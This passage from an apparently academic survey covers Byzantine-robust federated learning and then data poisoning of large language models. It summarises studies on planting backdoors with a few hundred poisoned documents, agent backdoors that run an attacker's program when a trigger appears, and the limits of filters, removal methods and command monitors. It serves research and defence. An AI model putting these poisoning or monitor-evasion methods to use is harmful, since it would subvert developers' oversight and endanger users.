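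If the server allows for one Byzantine participant, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return 0. Any rule with a finite robustness coefficient must do the same, because the nine identical values could be the complete honest set. This barely lowers overall accuracy. If one patient in 1,000 has the disease, a model that misses every case can still be right 99.9% of the time.

Robust rules can do this kind of damage even when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a model on handwritten digits with 20 honest participants in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. They made each digit rarer than the one before it and gave different digits to different participants. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, but Krum reached only 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. When the participants' data were alike,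 all three rules scored at least 97.7%. Karimireddy and colleagues explain that the weaker models had learned only the two or three most common digits, and could still score above 80% because those digits made up most of the test images.

Centred clipping lost nothing in this test, because it shortens unusual vectors instead of discarding them.

Attackers can also make the imbalance worse. In the *mimic* attack, every Byzantine participant copies the messages of one honest participant, so those messages count several times. Each copy matches what an honest participant sent, so it passes any test of plausibility. With five copiers among 25 participants, accuracy fell to 37.3% under Krum and 64.3% under the median, compared with 92.7% under averaging.

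### When the server can recover the exact answer

Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, had already proved that no method can always minimise the average loss of the honest participants if even one participant may be Byzantine. They studied participants that choose a single number together without a server, and proposed the weaker goal of minimising some weighted average of the honest losses. Ideally, all honest participants would have equal weight. They showed that a method can guarantee non-zero weight to all but *f* of the honest participants, and to no more than that.

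With ten hospitals and *f* = 3, up to three hospitals may therefore have no influence, even if all ten are honest. If three are Byzantine, only four of the seven honest ones are guaranteed to influence the result. One method that achieves this limit computes the slope of each participant's loss at every possible value of the parameter. It discards the *f* largest positive slopes and the *f* most negative ones, and chooses a value at which the remaining slopes add up to zero.

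Recovering the exact honest answer takes overlapping data. Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, identified the precise condition, *2f-redundancy*. If $S$ is the set of honest participants and $L_i$ is the loss of participant *i*, every group $\hat S$ of *n* − 2*f* honest participants must have the same best models as the whole set:

$$\arg\min_\theta \sum_{i \in \hat S} L_i(\theta) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i \in S} L_i(\theta)$$

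For smooth, bowl-shaped (convex) losses, they proved that a server can always find the exact answer if this condition holds, and cannot if it fails.

Suppose six perfectly accurate sensors track an object, and one may be Byzantine. Three measure its north–south position and three its east–west position. Any four sensors include at least one of each kind and can therefore locate the object, so the condition holds. The server takes the majority reading in each direction. If only two sensors measured the east–west position, the other four could not locate the object, and the server could not tell which of the two was right if they disagreed.

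Gupta and Vaidya's proof that the condition is necessary starts with a run in which everyone is honest. The server's answer must minimise the total loss, so the participants' gradients add up to zero there. In a second run, participant 1 is Byzantine but reports exactly what it reported before. The server receives the same messages and gives the same answer, which must now minimise the total loss of the *other* participants. The gradients add up to zero both with and without participant 1, so participant 1's own gradient must also be zero. The same reasoning applies to every participant, so exact recovery requires a single model that minimises each participant's own loss.

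For the rare disease, this means that any *n* − 2*f* hospitals must include one that treats it. With ten hospitals and *f* = 1, at least three must treat it, which leaves two honest ones if one of them is Byzantine.

Real datasets seldom overlap so neatly. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) describes a looser version, in which the best models of different groups may be a small distance ε apart. The server can then find a model whose distance from the honest optimum is on the order of ε.

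### Measuring how much honest gradients differ

Training a neural network rarely satisfies these conditions exactly, so researchers usually describe heterogeneity through gradients. The simplest measure assumes that the variance of the honest gradients never exceeds some number *G*², whatever the model's parameters are. Allouah and colleagues point out that this assumption fails even for fitting a straight line. They use a more flexible one, *(G,B)-gradient dissimilarity*, which lets honest participants disagree more when the model is far from its best setting:

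$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla L_i(\theta) - \nabla L_H(\theta) \rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla L_H(\theta) \rVert^2$$

Here *H* is the set of *h* honest participants and $L_H$ is their average loss. The left side is the variance of their gradients. *G* limits the disagreement that remains at the best model, where the average gradient is zero. *B* limits how quickly the disagreement grows as the average gradient gets longer.

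The counterexample has two honest participants, each with one data point. The first participant's loss is θ²/2, which is smallest at θ = 0. The second participant's point contains no information about θ, so its loss is constant. The two gradients are θ and 0. Their variance is θ²/4, which has no upper limit, so no value of *G* is large enough on its own. But the average gradient is θ/2, and its square is also θ²/4, so the condition holds with *G* = 0 and *B* = 1.

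*B* tends to be large when some participants' losses are much steeper than the average. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that *B*² never needs to exceed 2*r* − 1, where *r* is the largest curvature of any participant's loss divided by the smallest curvature of the average loss.

### A breakdown point below one half

Allouah and colleagues proved that differences between honest participants lower the share of Byzantine participants that any method can tolerate. A method can guarantee a limited error only if

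$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

Below this breakdown point, some error is still unavoidable. If the error is the amount by which the honest average loss exceeds its minimum, then in the worst case it is at least

$$\frac{G^2}{8\mu} \cdot \frac{f}{n - (2 + B^2)f}$$

where μ is the smallest curvature of the average loss. More rounds of training cannot reduce this error. A similar bound on the length of the final gradient applies to neural networks, whose losses may have many low points.

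The breakdown point is the classical value of one half when *B* = 0 and falls to one third when *B*² = 1. The table shows the second factor of the error bound for 100 participants.

| Byzantine participants | *B*² = 0 | *B*² = 1 | *B*² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.235 | 0.308 | 4 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 3 | no limit |
| 33 | 0.97 | 33 | no limit |
| 34 | 1.06 | no limit | no limit |

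Going from 10 to 30 Byzantine participants multiplies the bound by 21 when *B*² = 1, but by only six when *B* = 0.

An example with three participants shows where the limit of one third comes from. Participant 1 has the loss (θ − *z*)²/2, which is lowest at *z*. Participant 3 has the loss θ²/2, which is lowest at 0. Participant 2's data have no bearing on θ, so its loss is constant. If participant 3 is Byzantine, the correct answer is *z*, and if participant 1 is Byzantine, it is 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so in one of them it must be wrong by at least half of *z*, however large *z* is. In both cases the honest gradients satisfy the condition with *G* = 0 and *B* = 1. Participant 2 is honest and forms a majority with either of the others, but its gradient is always zero, so it doesn't help the server tell which of them is Byzantine.

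The general proof replaces these participants with groups. One group of *f* participants has losses minimized at *z*, another group of *f* has losses minimized at 0, and the remaining *n* − 2*f* have the flatter loss θ²/(2*K*), also minimized at 0. The honest set consists of the third group plus either of the first two. As *K* increases, the third group's loss becomes flatter, and the dissimilarity condition allows *z* to be further from 0. At or above the breakdown point, *K* can be arbitrarily large, so the error is unbounded. Below it, the condition caps *K*, and the largest permitted value gives the error bound.

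Allouah and colleagues observed a similar early failure in an experiment. They trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest participants, each holding images of only one digit, and up to nine Byzantine participants that reversed the sign of their gradients. Four robust methods all failed once more than a quarter of the participants were Byzantine.

The theoretical limit is close to the best possible one. A server that uses a rule with robustness coefficient κ can keep the squared length of the final gradient to about κ*G*²/(1 − κ*B*²) if κ*B*² is below 1. With the smallest possible coefficient, *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), this condition is exactly *f*/*n* < 1/(2 + *B*²). Known rules have larger coefficients, so their guarantees cover fewer combinations of *f*/*n* and *B*². With ten Byzantine participants out of 100, an ideal rule would work for any *B*² below 8. For the trimmed mean, the best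 proven upper bound on κ is 0.84, so its guarantee covers only *B*² below about 1.2.

Heterogeneity also slows training in this analysis. If ten of 100 participants are Byzantine and *B*² = 4, a server using an ideal rule would need about twice as many rounds as with *B* = 0. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether every robust method must slow down like this.

### How many hospitals must see the disease

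The breakdown point can be turned into a head count. Suppose the model already suits every patient except those with the rare disease. Of the *h* = *n* − *f* honest hospitals, *m* see the disease and send the same gradient *v*, while the others send 0. The average gradient is (*m*/*h*)*v*, and the variance is (*m*/*h*)(1 − *m*/*h*)‖*v*‖². With *G* = 0, the dissimilarity condition then requires

$$B^2 \ge \frac{h}{m} - 1$$

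Putting the smallest such *B*² into the breakdown formula gives *f*/*n* < *m*/(*m* + *h*), which simplifies to *m* > *f*, so the honest hospitals that see the disease must outnumber the Byzantine participants. Gupta and Vaidya's condition gives the same requirement. With ten hospitals, one of them Byzantine, the guarantee fails if only one honest hospital sees the disease, because the breakdown point is then exactly 10%, equal to the Byzantine fraction. If two see it, the breakdown point rises to about 18%.

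Karimireddy and colleagues make a more hopeful argument about large neural networks. A model with enough parameters can often fit everyone's data at once, so every honest gradient is zero at the best model and *G* = 0. The unavoidable error then disappears, and they prove that training can reach the exact optimum despite Byzantine participants. Their proof also requires *B* to be small, which may be realistic for hospitals whose patients differ moderately. But if only one hospital sees a disease, *B*² is at least *h* − 1, however large the model is.

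Some newer defences try to spare honest outliers. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes one that adjusts the weights of participants it has already flagged as Byzantine, and another that compares updates using a reference model trained on public data. Restoring weight to a flagged hospital also restores it to any attacker that behaves like that hospital. Public data are more promising because the participants do not control them, but the data can support an honest update about the rare disease only if they include cases of it.

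### Averaging before filtering

When more than a few participants hold unusual data, a server can do better by mixing the vectors before it applies a robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed *bucketing*:

1. The server shuffles the *n* vectors at random.
2. It divides them into buckets of *s* vectors each.
3. It averages the vectors in each bucket.
4. It applies a rule such as the median to the bucket averages.

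The averages of honest buckets vary less than the vectors of individual honest participants, because each bucket combines data from several sources. With *s* vectors per bucket, the variance is smaller by a factor of *s*. But one Byzantine vector corrupts the average of its whole bucket. If five of 25 participants are Byzantine, buckets of two give 13 averages, of which up to five may be corrupted. Buckets of three give only nine averages, so five corrupted ones would be a majority.

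In the digit experiments without attackers, buckets of two raised accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6% with the median and from 89.9% to 93.3% with Krum. Under the mimic attack, they raised accuracy from 78.9% to 91.2% with the geometric median, but Krum reached only 53.2%.

*Nearest-neighbour mixing*, which Allouah and colleagues introduced in *Fixing by Mixing*, avoids the random shuffle:

1. For each vector, the server measures the distance to all the others.
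2. It selects the *n* − *f* nearest vectors, including the vector itself.
3. It replaces the original vector with the average of those it selected.
4. It applies a robust rule to the *n* new vectors.

The example of the ten hospitals shows how the two methods differ. Suppose all ten are honest, but the server has to allow for one Byzantine participant. Hospitals that see the disease send 10, and the others send 0.

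| Method | One hospital sees the disease | Two see it | Four see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buckets of two, then median | 0 | 0 | 5 (in 20 of 21 shuffles) |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing, then median | 0 | 1.11 | 3.33 |

When two hospitals see the disease, each hospital that sent 0 has only seven others that did the same. Its nine nearest vectors, counting its own, must therefore include one 10, and its new value is their average, 10/9, or 1.11. The model can now learn about the disease, though more slowly than under plain averaging. If only one hospital sees the disease, its vector still has no effect.

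Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes a rule's robustness coefficient from κ to at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1)$$

This is a large improvement when Byzantine participants are rare. If one participant in 100 is Byzantine, a coefficient of 6 falls to about 0.57. If ten in 100 are, the formula gives Krum a limit of 6.7, slightly worse than the 6.56 already proven without mixing.

The experimental results are more favourable than the formula suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 17 participants, four of them Byzantine, and gave the honest ones very different data. They tried five attacks on each method, and the table gives each method's lowest accuracy. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

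| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

With the geometric median, bucketing did better against three of the five attacks but failed badly against the other two. Even the best method lost 19 percentage points of accuracy in its worst case. These figures use the highest accuracy reached at any time during training, so a server that stopped at another time could have ended with a less accurate model.

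In a harder test of heterogeneity, Allouah and colleagues fitted a regression model with seven honest and three Byzantine participants, giving each honest participant a single, different data point. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean. Training succeeded against four attacks, including the mimic attack, although they slowed it down. A theory based on *G* alone cannot explain this result, because regression problems generally have no finite *G*. However, the theorem allows three Byzantine participants in ten only if *B*² is below 4/3, and four known attacks do not cover everything a Byzantine participant could do.

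They also compared their predicted error with the measured error for 20 honest participants and a growing number of Byzantine ones. The two followed similar curves, but once more than a quarter of the participants were Byzantine, the predicted error was larger than the loss of the untrained model, so the guarantee was meaningless.

### Learning without a trusted server

Hospitals may not want to trust any single organisation to run the server. They could instead exchange gradients directly, but a Byzantine hospital could then send different vectors to different recipients. Agreeing on a point within the convex hull of the honest vectors would take far too many participants for a large model. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) showed that learning requires only a weaker property, called *averaging agreement*.

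Each honest participant starts with a vector. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two of these vectors. After a procedure that depends on a chosen number *N*, the honest participants' vectors must be at most Δ/2^*N* apart, and their average must have moved by at most *C*Δ. The constant *C* limits how far the Byzantine participants can shift that average, relative to Δ.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that averaging agreement and learning without a server are equivalent. To learn, the participants run averaging agreement on their gradients, update their own copies of the model, and then run it again on the parameters to keep the copies close together. Conversely, a correct learning method solves averaging agreement if each participant uses the squared distance from its starting vector as its loss, because the average loss is lowest at the average of the vectors. Every limit on one problem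 therefore applies to the other. In particular, if messages can take any length of time to arrive, neither is possible when *n* is 3*f* or less.

They gave two methods for such networks. In *minimum-diameter averaging*, each participant waits for a certain number of vectors, drops *f* of them so that the rest are as close together as possible, and averages those. This requires *n* ≥ 6*f* + 1. The other method requires only *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. It uses extra messages to prevent a Byzantine participant from telling different participants different things, and then applies the trimmed mean.

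Tolerating more Byzantine participants greatly reduces accuracy. With 100 participants, ten of them Byzantine, and everyone waiting for 90 vectors, no method can achieve a *C* below about 0.22. The formulas of El-Mhamdi and colleagues give about 0.69 for minimum-diameter averaging and 4.2 for the trimmed-mean method. The trimmed-mean guarantee therefore allows the result's distance from the honest average to be more than four times the largest distance between any two honest vectors. But minimum-diameter averaging may have to compare nearly six trillion groups of vectors. A faster variant, in which each participant drops the *f* vectors furthest from its own, needs at least 7*f* + 1 participants.

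In tests with ten machines and *f* = 1, minimum-diameter averaging made training up to 1.7 times slower when the machines had similar data and almost three times slower when their data differed. The trimmed-mean method was more than ten times slower even with similar data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also warn that their methods, like other Byzantine-robust ones, may discard minorities whose views differ greatly from the rest.

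### What privacy adds to the cost

Hospitals keep their scans to themselves, but gradients can still reveal information about individual patients. The standard protection is *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one record can affect the output. A method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible outputs,

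$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

Here ε measures privacy loss. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, one patient's record can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. To achieve this without trusting the server, each hospital caps the length of its gradients at a fixed maximum and adds random noise before sending them.

The noise makes attacks harder to detect. Suppose the honest gradients have a variance of 1, and each hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of a million entries. The noise adds 1,000,000 × 0.01² = 100 to the variance, bringing it to 101. If 100 honest participants averaged their vectors, the noise would mostly cancel, leaving a squared error of about 1. With ten Byzantine participants, even a rule with the best possible robustness coefficient, 0.125, guarantees only that the squared error stays below about 12.6.

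A rule can do better by examining the spread in each direction separately, because the noise is thin in any one direction. But some cost remains. In *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023), Allouah and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error of any method that is both private and robust. Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, list the error of a method from the same line of work, Safe-DSHB. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is

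$$\frac{d}{h\varepsilon^2} + \frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{f}{n}M^2$$

where *d* is the number of parameters and *M* is the maximum length of a gradient. The first term is the cost of privacy alone, the last is the cost of robustness alone, and the middle one arises only when a system needs both. Halving ε quadruples the first two terms. Recruiting more participants reduces only the first if the Byzantine share stays the same. For a large model, though, the first term is much the biggest, so most of the lost accuracy comes from privacy itself.

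This result assumes that gradients have a maximum length, which is false even for a simple quadratic loss. Islamov and colleagues removed that assumption by combining robust aggregation with clipping and two layers of momentum. With attackers but no privacy noise, the error in their guarantee vanishes when all honest participants have the same data. If privacy noise is added, some error remains even then, because the bound also depends on the randomness of the gradients and the model's initial error.

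They also found that the error claimed for a 2025 method, DP-BREM, is smaller than the proven minimum. The claim depends on all participants' momentum vectors coming from the same distribution, which is not true of hospitals with different patients.

Encryption can hide the vectors without adding noise, but a server that receives only their sum cannot compare them. Li and colleagues describe schemes that split the work between two servers, which can then calculate how similar the gradients are while protecting participants' privacy. This keeps the robust rule usable, but it requires more computation and two servers that do not collude.

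Differential privacy also makes a rare disease harder to learn, even when every hospital is honest. If only three patients in the whole dataset have it and ε = 0.1, then, ignoring δ, their records can make any outcome at most $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, times as likely. If a model trained without those patients had a 10% chance of learning to recognise the disease, including them could raise that chance to at most 13.5%.

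## From 2022: whether poisoned data makes large models impossible to secure

Most people who contribute to a large language model do so by writing web pages, reviews and comments. A developer collects this text and computes the gradients on its own machines, so a malicious contributor can attack only through *data poisoning*, which means changing a model's behaviour by inserting harmful examples into its training data.

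El-Mhamdi and colleagues argued in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* that no future technique will remove the threat of poisoned data. In their view, a large model can be highly accurate or secure, but not both.

### The impossibility argument

The argument starts with how much data accurate models need. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, and all the world's books have perhaps ten trillion. A billion people who each type 300 words a day produce about a thousand trillion words in a decade, so developers are tempted to use text nobody has checked. Social media conversations made up half of the training data for PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, and Wikipedia only 4%.

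The people who wrote this text also disagree with each other. Asked to complete "the greatest tennis player of all time is", one person would write Roger Federer and another Serena Williams, and collecting more text from both would not resolve the disagreement. Because writers differ so much, a malicious one is hard to identify.

Gradient descent repeatedly averages vectors computed from different users' data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore argue that secure training is at least as hard as *secure mean estimation*, which means estimating the average of the honest vectors when some vectors are false. As with averaging agreement, finding the average is itself a learning problem, so a method that was secure for every learning problem would have to be secure for this one too.

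Secure mean estimation has a lower bound. Suppose there are *n* users, of whom *f* are malicious, and every vector lies within a distance Δ of zero. No method can guarantee that its squared error is at most

$$\frac{f^2 \Delta^2}{2(n-f)^2}$$

The proof again compares two worlds that look the same. Let *u* be a unit vector. In both worlds, *n* − *f* users send −Δ*u* and the other *f* send Δ*u*.

1. If the *f* users who sent Δ*u* are malicious, the honest average is −Δ*u*.
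2. If those users are honest and *f* of the others are malicious, the honest average is $-\Delta u + \frac{2f}{n-f}\Delta u$.

The two averages are 2*f*Δ/(*n* − *f*) apart. Any single answer must be at least half that distance from one of them, so its squared error in that world is at least *f*²Δ²/(*n* − *f*)², which is twice the bound.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with one malicious user in 1,000 and a model with 10¹² parameters. They expect Δ to grow with the square root of the number of parameters, which makes it about a million here. The proof gives an unavoidable squared error of (1,000,000/999)², or about a million. The stated bound is weaker by a factor of two, so it gives about half a million.

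### A large number and a small displacement

A squared error of a million is a distance of 1,000, or only 0.1% of Δ, which is a million. Spread evenly over the trillion parameters, this error would shift each one by 0.001 on a scale where users' values range from −1 to 1. The squared error looks large because the model has so many parameters, and the attacker's relative influence would be the same in a model with ten parameters.

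A server that caps the length of every vector at Δ before averaging, as in the phone example, comes close to this limit, because the malicious users can then move the result by at most 2*f*Δ/*n*, or 0.2% of Δ. If each user's loss is the squared distance from that user's vector, an answer halfway between the two averages raises the honest users' average loss in the second world by only about 0.025%.

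The bound also describes a worst case, in which a small group sends the exact opposite of what everyone else sends. The error may be much smaller on typical data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that robust methods work when honest users have similar data and supply enough of it, but they consider this assumption dangerously unrealistic for language. They also call one malicious user in 1,000 extremely optimistic, given that Facebook removed about six billion fake accounts in 2019. If a third of users were malicious, the unavoidable error would be half of Δ, which is too large to ignore.

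With few malicious users, the argument depends on whether a displacement of 0.1% can do serious harm. Theory suggests that it should do very little to average performance. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that when the loss is smooth and the clean model minimizes it, a small poisoned share ε of the data moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, but raises the loss on clean data by an amount proportional to ε². The increase is smaller because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum. If ε is 0.001, ε² is one in a million.

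Their own training runs did not follow this rule. The damage grew as a fractional power of ε, which smooth losses of this kind cannot produce but data with occasional extreme values can. In a simplified regression model with such data, Halder and colleagues derive a power of *q*/(*q* + 2), where a smaller *q* means that extreme values are more common. With *q* = 2, damage grows with the square root of ε, so a poisoned share of 0.001 counts as about 0.03. Language data have many rare and extreme examples, but it is still a hypothesis that the simplified model's result applies to a real language model.

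### Turning false gradients into false data

Proofs about Byzantine participants usually assume they can send any vector. Someone who can only post text has less freedom, and critics have called arbitrary false gradients unrealistic in production federated learning. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) showed that, under certain conditions, limiting an attacker to poisoned data does not protect the model.

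They studied systems in which each user has a personal model and everyone shares a global one. A penalty in the loss keeps the personal models close to the global one. The losses must be convex, and a user who supplies enough honest data must eventually get the personal model that fits those data. Under these conditions, an attacker can steer the global model to a chosen target with false gradients that settle down over time if and only if the attacker can steer it arbitrarily close to that target with false data. The conversion works as follows:

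1. The attacker finds the constant gradient that would hold the global model at the target against everyone else's pull.
2. The attacker works out which personal model would produce that gradient.
3. The attacker labels a large set of examples as that personal model would, and submits them as ordinary data.

The system then learns the false personal model because it is designed to learn from every active user. Farhadkhani and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with a target model that read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attacker needed only 2,000 false examples against 60,000 honest ones. In a related test with false gradients, a simple change to the penalty stopped the attacker from taking control. Making the penalty proportional to the distance between the personal and global models, instead of the square of that distance, put a fixed limit on each user's influence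 on the global model.

Because of the equivalence, impossibility results also apply to data poisoning. No method can guarantee an error smaller than *f*/(*n* − *f*) times the largest disagreement between honest users. For one malicious user in 1,000, this fraction is again about 0.1%.

The theorem does not cover deep neural networks. If two neurons in the same layer swap places, along with their connections, the parameters change but the network computes the same function. A user's data therefore cannot determine a single preferred set of parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues can apply their theory only to the last layer of a network whose other layers are fixed. The neuron swap is also a problem for the impossibility argument, because it shows that two models can have parameters that are far apart and still behave identically.

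*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tested whole networks. The attacker chose a malicious gradient and searched for images that would produce a similar one. The match is imperfect because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers and a network has far more parameters. Even so, when the server used plain gradient descent and averaging, poisoning 1% of the images made training collapse in three runs out of four. When the server used MultiKrum set to tolerate 10%, poisoning 5% of the images drastically reduced accuracy.

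The attack failed to ruin a network trained with Adam, a widely used method that rescales each update. With a fifth of the data poisoned, the network's best accuracy fell from 67.1% to 62.1%, and it took 22 passes through the data instead of four to reach it. Developers usually train the type of network used in language models with Adam or a similar method. The attacker also knew the model's parameters and made new images at every step, and someone who posts text on the web can't do either. These experiments are therefore weak evidence that poisoned text could make a large language model useless.

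### Why 250 documents can be enough

A backdoor needs much less influence, because it affects only inputs that contain its secret trigger. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch.

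Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) per parameter, though they trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated each combination three times. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it.

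One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough for the attack to work at every model size. In the largest model's training data, those 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. The smallest model was trained on less than a twentieth as much clean text, and the attack was about equally effective on both.

This is probably because clean documents do not contain the trigger. The model learns nothing from them about what should follow it, so adding more of them does little to counteract the poison. The poisoned documents resemble data from the only hospital that treats a rare disease, in that no other source covers the same cases, but here the contributor is malicious and no robust rule filters out its influence.

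This result shows that parameter distance is a poor measure of harm. Applied to the poisoned share alone, the formula from the impossibility proof gives an unavoidable displacement of less than two millionths of Δ. With such a small share, an attacker may fully succeed in planting a single hidden behaviour, even if the same share may do almost nothing to worsen the model's answers in general. El-Mhamdi and colleagues were right that small amounts of poison can be dangerous, but their bound does not explain why.

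Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They trained a partly finished 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They also fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

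Later experiments mostly confirm that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the data, but the number needed varies with the behaviour. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 examples for fine-tuning models to comply after a trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make an AI agent secretly misuse its software tools. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

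Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the backdoor made a model answer in German when the user was called Michael. One model learned it from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. When the same model trained only on 100,000 poisoned examples, it answered in German at most 4% of the time. *SilentCall* similarly observes that clean examples keep a backdoor conditional on its trigger. A model that misbehaves all the time is easy to catch, so an attacker needs enough clean data to keep the behaviour hidden. Too much clean data can still weaken a small amount of poison, especially when most training steps no longer include a poisoned example.

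### Whether later training removes the poison

After *pretraining* a language model on web text, a developer trains it further on selected examples to make it helpful and safe. This later training might erase a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened their German backdoor, but they did not test a realistic sequence of later training.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program whenever it encountered a file path containing the name of a particular company. At the end of training, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, did so at least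 once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

The most effective documents stated in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update, that the path should trigger the command. They did not show an agent running it. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learned this as a fact about the world, and that later training taught it to use tools but did not correct this.

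The attack was much weaker when its trigger was a rare string of symbols. It worked on 20.0% of prompts in one run with 0.1% of the data poisoned, but on only 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the data). A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to teach a model to produce gibberish, but far too few to make an agent reliably run a harmful command after careful later training.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect of size. The poison made models favour one company over a competitor, such as Airbus over Boeing. After later training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two experiments may have had different results because they planted different kinds of behaviour. Clean text contains a lot of information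 about well-known companies, which competes with a false preference, but nothing about a secret trigger. The experiments also used different models and training data, so neither establishes what happens in the largest models.

### Filters and repairs

Developers train on only part of the data they collect, and an attacker cannot choose which part. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a poisoned comment on a web page would end up in a training set. Only 3.4% of the pages they sampled had a detectable comment section, 71.9% of inserted comments survived when text was extracted from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of targeted pages would add a poisoned comment to the training set. To get 250 poisoned documents into the data, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages, which is a lot of work for a person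 but feasible for a program that posts comments automatically.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of false claims written in natural language. Rewriting would probably stop the simplest attack of Souly and colleagues, but may do little against the attack of Hu and colleagues, which uses plain prose. A filter also cannot rely on finding the harmful behaviour itself. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) poisoned less than 0.005% of the tokens to teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt, neither of which appeared in the training data.

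Removing a backdoor from a finished model is easier if the developer knows the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) identifies the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the backdoor and changes the parameters to suppress it. After this change, attacks that inserted malicious code succeeded 0% of the time, with little effect on ordinary answers. But a developer usually does not know the trigger, and some backdoors are undetectable under cryptographic assumptions. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two general removal methods could not reliably eliminate a backdoor placed in the layer that turns words into numbers.

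Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command, so a separate program can block dangerous commands or ask a person to approve them. This program plays the same role as the monitor in the simplex architecture, and it works only for harm it can detect. *SilentCall* describes a series of detectors that caught every attack in its test, with false alarms on 1.73% of harmless cases. At that rate, 1,000 harmless tool calls a day would set off about 17 false alarms. A false medical answer is harder to intercept, because the monitor would need the correct answer to compare it with.

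### Certifying the people who supply data

El-Mhamdi and colleagues anticipated several of these remedies. They argue that using only curated sources would greatly reduce accuracy, because there is too little certified text. They accept that fine-tuning on reliable data reduces harm, but say it guarantees little, because a model that behaves well in most situations may still fail on an unexpected prompt. Testing cannot rule out such failures, because about 15% of the searches Google receives each day are new, so testers cannot try in advance everything users will ask.

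El-Mhamdi and colleagues mainly propose certifying data providers. Ideally, this would rely on *proof of personhood*, which gives every person one unique digital identity that others can verify. Existing approaches only approximate this, typically through a web of trust in which people vouch for those they know. Similar methods could certify a provider's expertise, so that a model could give more weight to doctors on medical questions. They also want large public datasets of human judgments about how AI systems should behave. Until such protections exist, they want a moratorium on deploying large models trained mostly on user-generated data, and they want regulators to presume that a model breaks the law until its developer shows otherwise.

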